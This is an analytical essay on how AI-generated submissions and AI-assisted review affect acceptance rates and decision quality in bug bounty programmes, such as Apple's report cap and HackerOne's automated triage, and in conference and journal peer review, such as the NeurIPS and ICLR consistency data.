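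However, the score measures how useful a review is to read. A referee can write a long, specific and helpful review and still be wrong about whether the paper's main result holds. The study is therefore evidence against a collapse in effort, but it provides little evidence about separation or the bar. AI could also be keeping the scores high, because length is one of the six measurements and a language model can lengthen a review without extra work from the referee.

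An experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, found a small effect of this kind. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned some of the conference's reviewers and papers to one of two policies, one that banned language models and one that allowed limited help from them. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, but the policy had almost no effect on paper scores, final decisions or reviewers' confidence.

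The experiment tested a policy, and many reviewers didn't follow it. In a later survey, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one use that it didn't allow. If 60% of reviewers under the permissive policy used a model, the policy changed the behaviour of only 37.5% of reviewers, and the comparison would show any effect of using a model at little more than a third of its true size. Only 1,486 of the conference's 17,000 reviewers answered the survey, and rule-breakers may have been less willing to answer. Equal average scores also don't show that both groups favoured the right papers, since extra false acceptances could offset extra false rejections.

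### Apple's cap and the flaw it kept out

In August 2026, news outlets reported that a serious flaw in macOS had gone unnoticed because AI-written reports had swamped Apple. Leong (2026) writes that Apple's system refused to take the report, although the article's headline, *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, suggests that the flaw got lost in the queue.

In June, Apple capped how many new reports one researcher can have open at once, with a 30-day cool-off period. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, which relays a Financial Times investigation, the cap stopped Bynario, a seven-person start-up, from submitting a set of flaws that together might give an attacker full control of a Mac. Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. It had sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and five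 in 2026 when the portal stopped accepting more. Researchers can ask Apple for a higher limit. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) adds that Apple has since contacted Bynario and begun reviewing its findings.

TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* (2026) identifies the blocked flaw as CVE-2026-43760, a Screen Sharing flaw that Apple fixed on 27 July. This is doubtful because Apple was still reviewing the blocked findings in August, whereas Bynario had reported CVE-2026-43760 before 27 July, according to *No Country for Old Passwords*, an account of the Screen Sharing flaws by the security firm Calif. On 6 August, Apple fixed another Screen Sharing flaw in an emergency update and credited Bynario. That timing would fit better, but Calif doesn't connect the update to the cap.

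Apple's reviewers never received the report, so they didn't overlook it. If a reviewer had wrongly rejected it, an overseer could have found the mistake by checking rejected reports. But a report that the portal refuses isn't counted in the total, the rejections or the backlog, so it affects neither the rate nor any audit of the verdicts.

A cap on open reports also links intake to the speed of review. If a researcher may have K reports open and each takes T months to close, the researcher can send at most K/T a month. With a cap of five and a six-month review, the limit is ten reports a year, and a firm with 50 findings would need five years to send them all. Slower review therefore reduces submissions, which can make the load look lighter when reviewers are falling behind.

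### What automated triage decides

Many platforms now use AI to check AI-written submissions. By November 2026, Lee reported, the agents in HackerOne's system, Hai, were closing clear-cut spam, duplicate, informative and not-applicable reports, and were processing close to half of all volume. Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts. If a researcher comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews it, and programmes can reopen any report.

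In Lee's account, agents close reports on their own, but people still handle the more complex verdicts. An agent's most likely mistake is therefore closing a real finding. Suppose a platform receives 50,000 reports in a month, of which 12,500 are valid, and agents close 25,000. If 4% of those closures are mistakes, the platform loses 1,000 real findings, or 8% of the valid ones, and the valid-finding rate drops from 25% to 23%. Appeals will recover some of them, but only when the submitter reads the verdict and replies.

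Automation also limits the extra work for human reviewers. Lee puts October's triage throughput at about 2.4 times that of October 2025. If people delivered all the verdicts in 2025 and agents delivered half of them this October, people handled only about 20% more reports than a year earlier, although submissions had more than doubled.

Filtering by agents also changes the mix of reports that people review. If agents remove half the reports, nearly all of them invalid, the valid share of the human queue rises from 25% to about 50%. Wolfe's experiments suggest that reviewers will then miss fewer valid findings and probably accept more false ones, even with unchanged instructions.

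*HackenProof Triage Skill*, from another bounty platform, describes instructions for the AI agents Codex and Claude that cover more of the verdict. An agent following them checks that a report concerns the right version of the code, falls within scope and isn't a duplicate. It then decides the report's status and severity and writes the comments. Such an agent can run with or without a person approving the result, so the instructions alone don't show that HackenProof leaves verdicts to it. Bugcrowd says a member of its triage team reviews every automated submission by hand.

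Vendors usually support these systems with a figure for how often they agree with human reviewers. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* reports that the company's own triage agent costs $2 a report and matches human decisions 85% of the time, after calibration on 3,300 real reports. How good that is depends on the share of reports that are invalid. If 75% are invalid and the only choice is valid or invalid, a program that rejects everything agrees with people 75% of the time. At curl's 2025 rate, it would agree 95% of the time without finding a single valid report. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Gabriel Nitu, who built an AI triage system at the software company Splunk, calls a claim of 99% confidence "decoration" unless it comes with a defined set of cases, known answers and measured errors.

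### A new instrument in the middle of the series

Valid-finding rates from different periods are comparable only if the review process stays the same. HackerOne changed its process twice between the two months that Rice compared, March 2025 and March 2026. On 22 July 2025 it launched Hai Triage, which combines AI agents with human analysts (HackerOne, 2025). In October it split Hai into four agents, one of which removes duplicates (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If the new agent caught duplicates that people used to miss, that alone would have changed the rate, in a direction that depends on how HackerOne counts duplicates. The large-scale automatic closures began only in July 2026, so they can't have affected the 25%.

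The share of papers rated favourably can depend heavily on the reviewer. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers. Four gave 80–99% of them a "weak accept" or better, while the other two did so for 7–17%. A conference that replaced one of the harsh reviewers with one of the lenient ones could see its favourable share rise fivefold or more with the same papers. The reviewers also disagreed about which papers were better, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.66, so no single adjustment to the threshold would make their ratings agree.

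A harsh reviewer isn't necessarily a perceptive one. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, gave four models 200 articles that had already appeared in journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. The share for which a model wanted major revision or rejection ranged from 17.5% to 100%. Hamroun then planted one serious flaw in each article, and the models caught between 17% and 60.5% of them. The model that demanded major changes to every article had, in effect, a bar that nothing could clear, and its verdicts would have been the same for good and bad work. (Some of the criticism of the published articles may have been fair, since journals make mistakes too.)

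Even an update to the same model can change the results. *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026) labeled the same peer reviews with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and identical instructions, and the labels differed materially. A platform that updates its model unannounced can therefore change its rate of valid findings without changing any rule.

Repeat runs of a single model differ less. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a University of Auckland study of 14 October 2026 that covered nearly 14,000 AI-written reviews of ICLR papers. The steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave identical scores across ten runs on 56.5% of the papers. Ten matching scores is a demanding test, though Voss treats the result as a serious flaw. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time, independently on each run, would give ten matching scores on about 57% of papers.

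This kind of random variation matters most to individual authors and hardly affects the rate over thousands of submissions. Averaging several runs also reduces it, but can't correct a pass mark that is too high or too low. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), the older model GPT-4o-mini rated 230 papers from their abstracts, up to five times each. Averaging two runs raised the ranking's correlation from 0.40 to 0.46. But with a fixed pass mark of 6, agreement on which papers to reject stayed near 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, no matter how many runs were averaged. Moving the pass mark so that the model rejected the right share of papers raised agreement to around 0.3.

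### Errors that the finder and the checker share

A more serious problem arises when the same model, or a similar one, both finds flaws and checks reports of them. Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* says that Hai works with Claude, which many people also use to look for flaws.

Suppose submitters' tools produce 300 real findings and 10,000 false ones. Before submitting, they have a model check each finding, and it passes all the real ones and 5% of the false ones. The programme then receives 800 reports, of which 500 are false. If the programme's checker also passes 5% of false reports, but makes its mistakes independently, it accepts 25 of them. If it is the same model and makes the same mistakes, it accepts all 500.

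| Share of the finder's mistakes that the checker repeats | False reports accepted | Valid-finding rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 25 | 41% | 92% |
| 30% | 150 | 56% | 67% |
| 100% | 500 | 100% | 38% |

The table assumes that the real findings pass both checks. The rate is highest when the checking is worthless. The checker's 95% specificity on ordinary false reports doesn't reveal this, because the submitters have already removed the reports it would have caught. Shared errors can also hide real flaws. If both models wrongly judge dangerous code to be safe, the finder doesn't report it, and the checker may close a report from someone else.

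It is harder to establish how often models share errors than how often they agree. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that comments on the same paper by different AI models made the same criticism in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for different human reviewers. But the models may have agreed because they all spotted the paper's main weakness. Some similarity also comes from wording. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers reuse stock questions, such as how sensitive the method is, for papers with very different content.

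A December 2026 study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, described in Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), provides more direct evidence. They had eight models from different families review 1,404 conference submissions. Together, the models failed to mention 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

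Nine AI systems then decided which papers to accept based on the AI reviews. On 11.2% of the papers, all nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision. If their disagreements had been independent and equally likely on every paper, each system would have had to disagree 78% of the time to produce that rate. When the systems read human reviews instead, all nine disagreed with the conference on 5.8% of papers, so about half of the unanimous disagreement appeared only with the AI reviews. The conference may have been wrong about some of these papers, but nine votes from such a panel provide far less evidence than nine independent opinions.

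AI reviews can be as good as human ones, or better. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews scored higher on every measure they tried. Other comparisons they cite are mixed. Human reviewers of 119 articles at *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, while editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews on five of seven criteria. Even a model that reviews better than most people can still be a poor check on findings from models in its own family.

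Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, recommends finding flaws with one model and validating them with a different one. This should help, though Wei's results suggest that models from different companies still share blind spots. In Nitu's system at Splunk, two AI reviewers, on different models where possible, examine the code separately, and the system compares their conclusions only after both have finished. It also requires positive proof before it calls a report false or a duplicate. If the reviewers still disagree or the proof is missing, the system posts no verdict and leaves the case for a person, so some reports that would have received wrong verdicts are left undecided instead.

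## Peer review, where organisers largely set the accepted share

A bug bounty can accept every valid report, but a conference has limited space, and researchers value acceptance partly because most papers are rejected. If the organisers rank the manuscripts and accept the top 32%, the accepted share is 32% however many manuscripts authors submit and however good they are.

### Ranking with a cutoff

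Reviewers score the manuscripts, and the organisers set the acceptance threshold so that their chosen share, α, scores above it. The measured rate always equals α, so it can't reveal a change in the base rate p. In the invented example below, "good" means good enough by some fixed standard, reviewers make no mistakes, and submissions double.

| | Year one | Year two, weaker pool | Year two, stronger pool |
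|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Good papers | 3,200 | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| Accepted | 3,200 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Good but rejected | 0 | 0 | 6,400 |
| Accepted share | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Precision | 100% | 50% | 100% |

With the weaker pool, the organisers run out of good papers halfway down the list and keep accepting. With the stronger pool, they reject 6,400 papers they would have accepted the year before. If a share p of submissions is good and the organisers accept a share α, precision can't exceed p/α and sensitivity can't exceed α/p, however good the reviewing is.

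If the number of places is fixed instead, the accepted share falls as submissions rise. ICLR (2026) received 135 valid workshop proposals and accepted 40, or 30%, "based on the number of available rooms". With twice as many proposals, the share would have been 15%. Organisers can also choose a low share as policy. NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of 496 papers, about 8%, in a new track for position papers, and attributed the low rate partly to its strategy for the pilot.

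### How steady the share is in practice

The evidence that organisers set the share is less direct for the main programmes. The ICLR figures for 2023 and 2025 below come from a forum tally in *Record-Breaking Submissions* (root, 2025). Its count of 2025 acceptances matches ICLR's own.

| | Submissions | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | 25.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
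| ICLR 2023 | 4,955 | 1,575 | 31.8% |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,672 | 3,704 | 31.7% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |

NeurIPS accepted about 23% in 2014, when it had only 1,678 submissions. If it had accepted the same number of papers in 2025 as in 2021, its share would have dropped to 11%. These conferences seem to hold the share roughly constant and let the programme grow, though ICLR's share dropped in 2026.

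Whether organisers reject papers to hit a number is disputed. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, argues that venue capacity limits acceptances and that senior area chairs, who each oversee dozens of papers, often have to make the cuts. Two NeurIPS senior area chairs, Ahmad Beirami and Atlas Wang, publicly objected to the practice. A forum post, *A Shock to the AI Research Community*, quotes an anonymous senior area chair who said there were about 400 such rejections at NeurIPS 2025. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the NeurIPS programme chairs replied that they had ended up comfortably below capacity and that space played a "negligible role".

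The chairs are the better source on the final total, but they also say they had discussed space with the senior area chairs and monitored it closely, so both accounts could be partly right. The dispute matters less for the rate than for the authors, because restoring 400 papers would have raised the accepted share from 24.5% to 26.4%, still close to earlier years.

Organisers can arrive at the usual acceptance rate without a quota. The NeurIPS chairs say they calibrated decisions against the standard of previous years, and in a passage about upholding that standard they describe the 24.52% acceptance rate as "on par with that of previous years". Area chairs know the usual rate too. In *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience*, Mao reports that four of his seven assigned papers had high ratings from every reviewer, and compares this with the 20–25% that NeurIPS typically accepts.

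ICLR's public ratings suggest that the quality of submissions fell while the share accepted held steady. The conference used the same rating scale from 2023 to 2025, on which a 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that the share of papers whose first-round ratings averaged 6 or more fell from 21% to 13% over those years. The number of such papers rose by about half, from roughly 1,000 to 1,520, while the number of accepted papers rose by 135%.

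The accepted share stayed at 32% while the share that reviewers initially placed above the line fell by more than a third. Reviewers made up some of the difference by raising ratings after the first round. Among papers that reached a decision, they raised 17% of ratings in 2023 and 30% in 2025, mostly on papers that ICLR later accepted. The records don't show whether the higher ratings led to the acceptances or followed them.

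Even at a conference with an absolute standard, the acceptance rate could be a poor measure of quality, because authors decide whether to submit. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models a conference that accepts any paper scoring above a threshold. In the model, stricter reviewing also deters weak submissions, so it can lower or raise the acceptance rate, depending on how quality varies across papers.

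### The same papers before two committees

The accepted share can't show whether organisers accept the right papers, so two sets of NeurIPS chairs tested their decisions directly. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, in which reviewers and area chairs didn't know which papers had a second copy.

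| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Papers one committee accepted and the other rejected, as a share of acceptances | 49% | 51% |

If each committee accepts a fraction a of the papers at random, they disagree on 2a(1 − a) of them, which gives the chance figures. The committees disagreed less often than that, but a rerun would still have replaced about half the accepted papers. The 2021 figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Leaving those out raises disagreement to 26.6%, slightly above the 2014 level.

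A rerun that replaces half the list doesn't mean that half the accepted papers were bad choices, since two committees can accept the same core of strong papers and make different mistakes on others. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) fits a model of reviewing to the NeurIPS results. In the model, a rerun also keeps about half the list, but 63% of the papers in the top quarter by quality get in. A paper ranked between the top 10% and the top 25% has about an even chance of acceptance, and one from the bottom half has a 5% chance.

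The share of papers that organisers accept affects how arbitrary the selection is. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that its 2021 committees picked for talks or special mention, about 3% of the total, each committee would have rejected 89% of the other's choices. If it had accepted 34%, by promoting the rejected papers that area chairs had marked as borderline, each would have rejected 43%. Longer lists overlap more by chance, though, and relative to chance the committees agreed no more at 34% than at their actual 23%.

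The experiment itself raised NeurIPS's accepted share from 24.6% to 25.6%. When two committees reviewed the same paper, the conference accepted it if either committee wanted it and nobody found a fatal flaw, which let in 92 extra papers.

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example if they chose the papers with the most references. So they looked at what happened to the 2014 papers over the next seven years. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores did correlate with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. However, accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any correlation among them harder to detect, and citations are a rough measure of merit.

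### ICLR from 2023 to 2027

The second NeurIPS experiment took place before ChatGPT existed. The nearest substitute for the years since is Arbuzov and colleagues' analysis of ICLR, which uses five years of public first-round ratings. The latest set, from 6 November 2026, covers 125,048 reviews of 40,458 papers submitted to ICLR 2027.

Their model gives each paper a quality s, drawn from a bell curve with a variance of 1. Each reviewer sees

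x = s + e

where e is an error with variance v, drawn afresh for every review. The reviewer then records x on the conference's rating scale. Two reviews of the same paper, before this rounding, have a correlation of 1/(1 + v), and the averages of two separate panels of n reviewers have a correlation of 1/(1 + v/n). Arbuzov and colleagues estimated v for each year by finding the value that best explained the mix of ratings that papers received. It rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027.

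They then simulated a conference for each year with that year's noise, rating scale and number of reviews per paper. The simulated organisers rank papers by average rating, accept the top 32%, and break ties at random. A paper belongs among the accepted papers if it is in the top 32% by quality.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed papers | 4,833 | 6,954 | 11,423 | 18,791 | 40,458 |
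| Correlation of two reviews | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Accepted papers that belong | 67.5% | 65.7% | 64.8% | 63.9% | 58.5% |
| List that a rerun returns | 56.4% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 47.0% |
| Top-tenth papers rejected | 13% | 15% | 16% | 17% | 25% |

The counts of reviewed papers are real, and every row below them comes from the model. Applied to the real pools, these percentages imply that the number of accepted papers that didn't belong rises more than tenfold, from about 500 in 2023 to about 5,400 in 2027, while an overseer would see a 32% share in both years.

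In the two-year bug bounty example, false acceptances and false rejections offset each other by coincidence. Here they must offset each other, because each accepted paper that doesn't belong takes the place of one that does. So the accepted share always matches the share that belongs, even if reviewers choose at random.

The 32% acceptance rate is an assumption based on ICLR's practice in 2024 and 2025, as the organisers have not yet decided on the 2027 papers. At 28%, which is closer to ICLR's 2026 rate, the result is slightly worse, with the share of accepted papers that belong on the list falling from 65.1% to 55.1% over the five years.

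### Why the simulated list got worse

From 2023 to 2025, the estimated variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, so ordinary disagreement among reviewers was more likely to put a paper on the wrong side of the acceptance line. The ratings don't fit an explanation based on careless reviewing, because reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less over that period, with the variance among their ratings falling from 2.27 to 2.05.

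The ratings bunched together because a smaller share of them were high. Ratings of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% of all ratings to 7.8%, and ratings of 5, just below the threshold, rose from 32.3% to 35.6%. The share of low ratings hardly changed. Either the new submissions were mostly middling, or reviewers had become reluctant to give an 8, and the ratings can't show which.

If papers did become more alike, the decline up to 2025 is less worrying than it sounds. The measure counts a paper ranked just outside the top 32% as a full mistake, even if it is nearly as good as the papers just inside. Readers lose little from a wrong choice between nearly equal papers, although it can still lose an author a job.

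Most of the damage in 2027 came from changes to the conference. ICLR replaced its six-level scale with a four-level one, and the average number of reviews per paper fell from 3.9 to 3.1. Arbuzov and colleagues rebuilt the simulated 2026 conference and changed one thing at a time.

| Change between 2026 and 2027 | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|
| Noisier reviews | 0.7 |
| Fewer reviews per paper | 2.5–3.1 |
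| Coarser rating scale | 1.6–2.2 |

The ranges depend on which change comes first, and the total is 5.4 points. With three reviews on a four-level scale, papers can get only a few different averages. In the simulation, 17% of papers score above 2.33 and another 21% score exactly 2.33, for example with two 2s and a 3. The organisers could accept any share from 17% to 38% without moving the cutoff of 2.33, but they would have to choose among tied papers by other means. With this scale, even reviewers who saw each paper's quality perfectly would put only 77.5% of the right papers on the list.

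The ratings were collected early in the discussion period, so some of the 2027 papers may have received more reviews later, which would recover part of the loss. Giving every paper 3.9 reviews would raise the share that belongs from 58.5% to 60.8%, but it would require about 33,000 extra reviews, or about fifty working years at three hours per review.

A more serious objection is that ICLR makes its decisions after the first-round ratings, once authors have replied, reviewers have discussed the paper, and area chairs have made recommendations. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found no significant trend in the noise of final ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025, and Arbuzov and colleagues found none in final scores either.

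They doubt that this agreement means better decisions. In a second simulation, they changed first-round ratings the way reviewers had changed similar ratings in 2025, but gave the simulated reviewers no new information. The correlation between two reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.26, against 0.33 in the real data, while the share of papers on the list that belonged there fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Some loss was almost inevitable because changes made without information can only add noise, whereas real replies often contain information. Still, the simulation shows that reviewers can agree more while making worse choices. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely moved during discussion, from 0.575 to 0.586, which also suggests that discussion mostly makes reviewers on the same committee agree with each other.

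"Quality" here means whatever reviewers' judgments have in common, including shared tastes and mistakes. It is also relative to each year's submissions, so the study can't show whether ICLR 2027 received more good research than ICLR 2023. A conference could sort its papers worse every year and still publish more discoveries, because it accepts far more papers.

The study also doesn't test whether AI caused the growth. Reviewed papers increased by 54% a year from 2023 to 2025. If that trend had continued, there would have been about 26,400 in 2027, but the actual number was roughly 14,000 higher. AI making papers easier to write is a plausible reason, but the ratings contain no information about who used it. The size of the excess is also uncertain, because a trend fitted to 2018–2022 would put it at almost 22,000.

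### Whether load makes review noisier

In several recent models, more submissions make reviewing less accurate, and less accurate reviewing attracts more submissions. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model a journal that can publish a fixed share k of the papers written in its field. Publication is worth v to an author and submitting costs c, so authors submit when their chance of acceptance exceeds c/v, as with bug bounties.

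Noisier review improves the odds for weak papers and worsens them for strong ones. More authors near the threshold then submit, so the review load L grows. Bergstrom and Gross argue that a higher load makes review noisier still, because editors invite their best reviewers first and then have to overwork them or ask less suitable people. The journal's acceptance rate, k/L, falls as the load rises. If the journal has room for 20% of a field's papers, it accepts half of its submissions when 40% of authors submit and a third when 60% do.

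Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, assume instead that a venue accepts a fixed share by rank. The rate then stays flat however bad the reviewing gets. In their model, doubling the noise lowers the average quality of accepted papers by 22%. They propose a voluntary lottery in which authors accept a chance of random rejection before review, to spare the reviewers. The noise after the lottery is

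σ_eff = σ · w^β

where σ is the noise when reviewers read everything, w is the share of submissions that reaches review, and β sets how strongly noise depends on load.

Tang and colleagues' main examples use β = 8, a very strong effect. If the lottery removed 10% of papers, noise would fall by 57%, since 0.9 to the eighth power is 0.43. If growth worked the same way, 10% more papers would double the noise. They offer ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 to support a link between scale and noise, but acknowledge that the limited data make calibration difficult. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that Tang and colleagues' own estimates of the spread among a paper's reviews were level from 2022 to 2025 (0.131, 0.136, 0.134 and 0.132). The number of reviewed papers more than tripled over those years.

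The NeurIPS experiments are also evidence against a strong effect. Submissions rose more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021 with no obvious change in disagreement. One reason may be that conferences recruit more reviewers as they grow, so the load on each reviewer rises more slowly than submissions. Recruiting enough reviewers had become harder by 2026. ICLR's fact sheet (2026) lists 68% more submissions than the year before but only 18% more reviewers, or about 42% more papers per reviewer. Arbuzov and colleagues' estimate of v rose by 9% that year, which would be a modest effect even if the load caused all of it.

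The NeurIPS chairs say that growth makes reviewing noisier. They had to recruit more first-time area chairs in 2025, and found that even experienced reviewers struggled with some new topics. They saw these plausible causes first-hand but didn't measure the effect. The ICLR figures for 2027 suggest that load may do more harm through organisers' decisions, because fewer reviews and a coarser scale did far more harm than noisier reviewers. Arbuzov and colleagues interpret both changes as a response to the growth in submissions, though ICLR may have had other reasons.

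The claim that noise attracts weaker papers has less evidence. It depends on authors having a fair idea of their chances. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, authors gave their papers a median 70% chance of acceptance, when the true rate was about 26%. Co-authors with several joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. People this optimistic would submit whether or not review was noisy. Noise could still matter for resubmission, because an author who regards a rejection as bad luck has good reason to try again.

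Resubmission also inflates the count of submissions. Zhang and colleagues found that repeatedly resubmitted borderline papers create much of the reviewing load in their model. If every rejected paper were resubmitted until it was accepted, with a 32% chance each time, the average paper would be counted about three times. An overseer who sees submissions triple therefore can't assume that researchers have written three times as many papers.

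Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, add that reviewers may change their behaviour. In their model, low-effort papers written to please reviewers increase the reviewing load, which makes superficial reviewing more attractive, and superficial reviewing in turn rewards such papers. Under the same rules, a field can settle into this state or into one of careful review and exploratory research. The inputs are illustrative, so the model shows how a field could get stuck in the first state but doesn't estimate whether any has.

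### Three acceptance rates for ICLR 2026

The accepted share also depends on which papers organisers count in the total. In its retrospective on the 2026 review process, ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions. It rejected 779 without review for breaking rules, authors withdrew 5,042, and 13,763 reached a decision. (These add up to 59 more than the total, which the retrospective doesn't explain.) ICLR accepted 5,355 papers.

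| Papers counted | Number | Accepted share |
|---|---|---|
| All valid submissions | 19,525 | 27.4% |
| Submissions not rejected at the desk | 18,746 | 28.6% |
| Papers that reached a decision | 13,763 | 38.9% |

ICLR reports its acceptance rate as 27.4% right after giving the numbers of decided papers it accepted and rejected, so a reader could easily mistake the rate for the share of decided papers that were accepted. A journalist who compared 27% at one conference with 39% at another might be comparing rates calculated in different ways.

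At ICLR 2026, withdrawn papers had an average rating of 3.36, lower than rejected papers (3.96) and accepted papers (5.39), according to Paper Copilot (2026), a site that tracks conference statistics. Authors who see poor scores often withdraw before the conference can reject their papers. If another 1,000 of the rejected papers had been withdrawn, the accepted share of papers that received a decision would have risen from 39% to 42% with the same papers accepted.

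The two denominators can also give different trends. ICLR accepted 31.3% of reviewed papers in 2024 and 32.2% in 2025, which looks steady. But the share accepted among papers that weren't withdrawn rose from 39.8% to 43.0%, as withdrawals rose from 21.5% to 25.2% of reviewed papers. Authors' chances of acceptance also affect whether they withdraw. At NeurIPS in 2021, papers outside the two-committee experiment had a 45% higher withdrawal rate than papers in it, probably because authors in the experiment had two chances of acceptance.

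ICLR received 7,922 more submissions in 2026 than in 2025 and accepted 1,653 more papers, a marginal acceptance rate of 21%. That rate shows how many places the organisers added, whereas in a bug bounty with accurate verdicts it would suggest that the extra submissions were worse than the old ones.

Desk rejections are more informative, because organisers don't have to reject a set share of papers for breaking rules. In 2026, ICLR checked submissions for references to papers that don't exist, a common sign of careless AI use. At least three people examined each flagged paper, and ICLR rejected those confirmed to contain invented references. ICLR says this partly explains why it desk-rejected a higher share of submissions than in past years, at 4%. Some of the increase may come from more thorough checking, since ICLR used an automated system to find the suspect references.

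## AI-assisted manuscripts and proofs

ICLR's public ratings don't record who used AI, so they can't show whether AI-written papers fare worse than others. In *More Versus Better*, the editors of the management journal *Organization Science* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difference at their journal. They ran an AI-text detector over the abstracts of 6,957 manuscripts submitted between January 2021 and February 2026, and compared the scores with the editorial decisions.

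### One journal's decisions, split by AI use

Submissions rose by 42% between the 23 months to November 2023 and the 23 months to November 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so just over half of the earlier period came after the release, although the editors describe that period as "before ChatGPT". The rise since the release may therefore be larger than 42%.

The number of manuscripts with little or no sign of AI fell, but the number of AI-written ones rose by more, so total submissions increased. Not all of the AI-written manuscripts are additional submissions, because when a regular contributor starts drafting with AI, their manuscripts move from the first group to the second even if they submit no more papers.

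The table covers manuscripts from after ChatGPT's release, and its last row is calculated from the others.

| AI score of the abstract | Manuscripts | Rejected at the desk | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |
| All | 4,715 | 47.5% | 10.3% |

The journal can still reject a paper after inviting its authors to revise it, so the last column does not show acceptance rates.

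An overseer who saw only the bottom row would learn little about the heavily AI-written manuscripts. The least AI-written manuscripts had nearly four times their invitation rate, but the heavily AI-written ones make up only a tenth of the total, so leaving them out would raise the overall rate only from 10.3% to 11.1%.

Unfinished reviews exaggerate the gap in invitations. Of the heavily AI-written manuscripts that went to reviewers, 32% had neither a rejection nor an invitation, compared with 6% in the lowest group. Most of these were presumably still under review, since heavy AI use is recent. Depending on their outcomes, the final invitation rate could be from 3.2% to 12.9% for the heavily AI-written group and from 11.9% to 15.5% for the lowest group. If the pending manuscripts do as well as the decided ones, the rates will be about 4.7% and 12.7%, a gap of about threefold rather than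 fourfold.

The pending reviews also explain why the two groups' overall rejection rates, 87.1% and 84.6%, look almost the same. The desk-rejection rates are better evidence because editors make those decisions before peer review.

The journal had roughly doubled its editors, from about 30 active senior editors to 60 and from six deputy editors to eleven, which may have limited any increase in rejections due to overwork. Some deputies still handled more than 250 manuscripts a year.

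### What the detector measures

The detector, Pangram, gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Its developer reports that it classifies 99.84% of human-written texts correctly. At that rate, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about eight of the 4,715 abstracts if people had written them all without help. It scored 473 above 0.7. An independent test that Gartenberg and colleagues cite found a false-positive rate below 0.1% and a miss rate between 0.45% and 3.8%, depending on which model wrote the text. False positives therefore can't account for the heavily AI-written group. If newer models write in ways that Pangram misses, the true number is higher.

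Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. Because abstracts are short, a score reflects both how much of the text AI seems to have written and how confident Pangram is. A score of 50% could mean that AI wrote half the abstract or that Pangram was unsure about all of it. The editors scored 230 manuscripts in full and found that a high score for the abstract usually meant heavy AI use throughout, though there were many exceptions.

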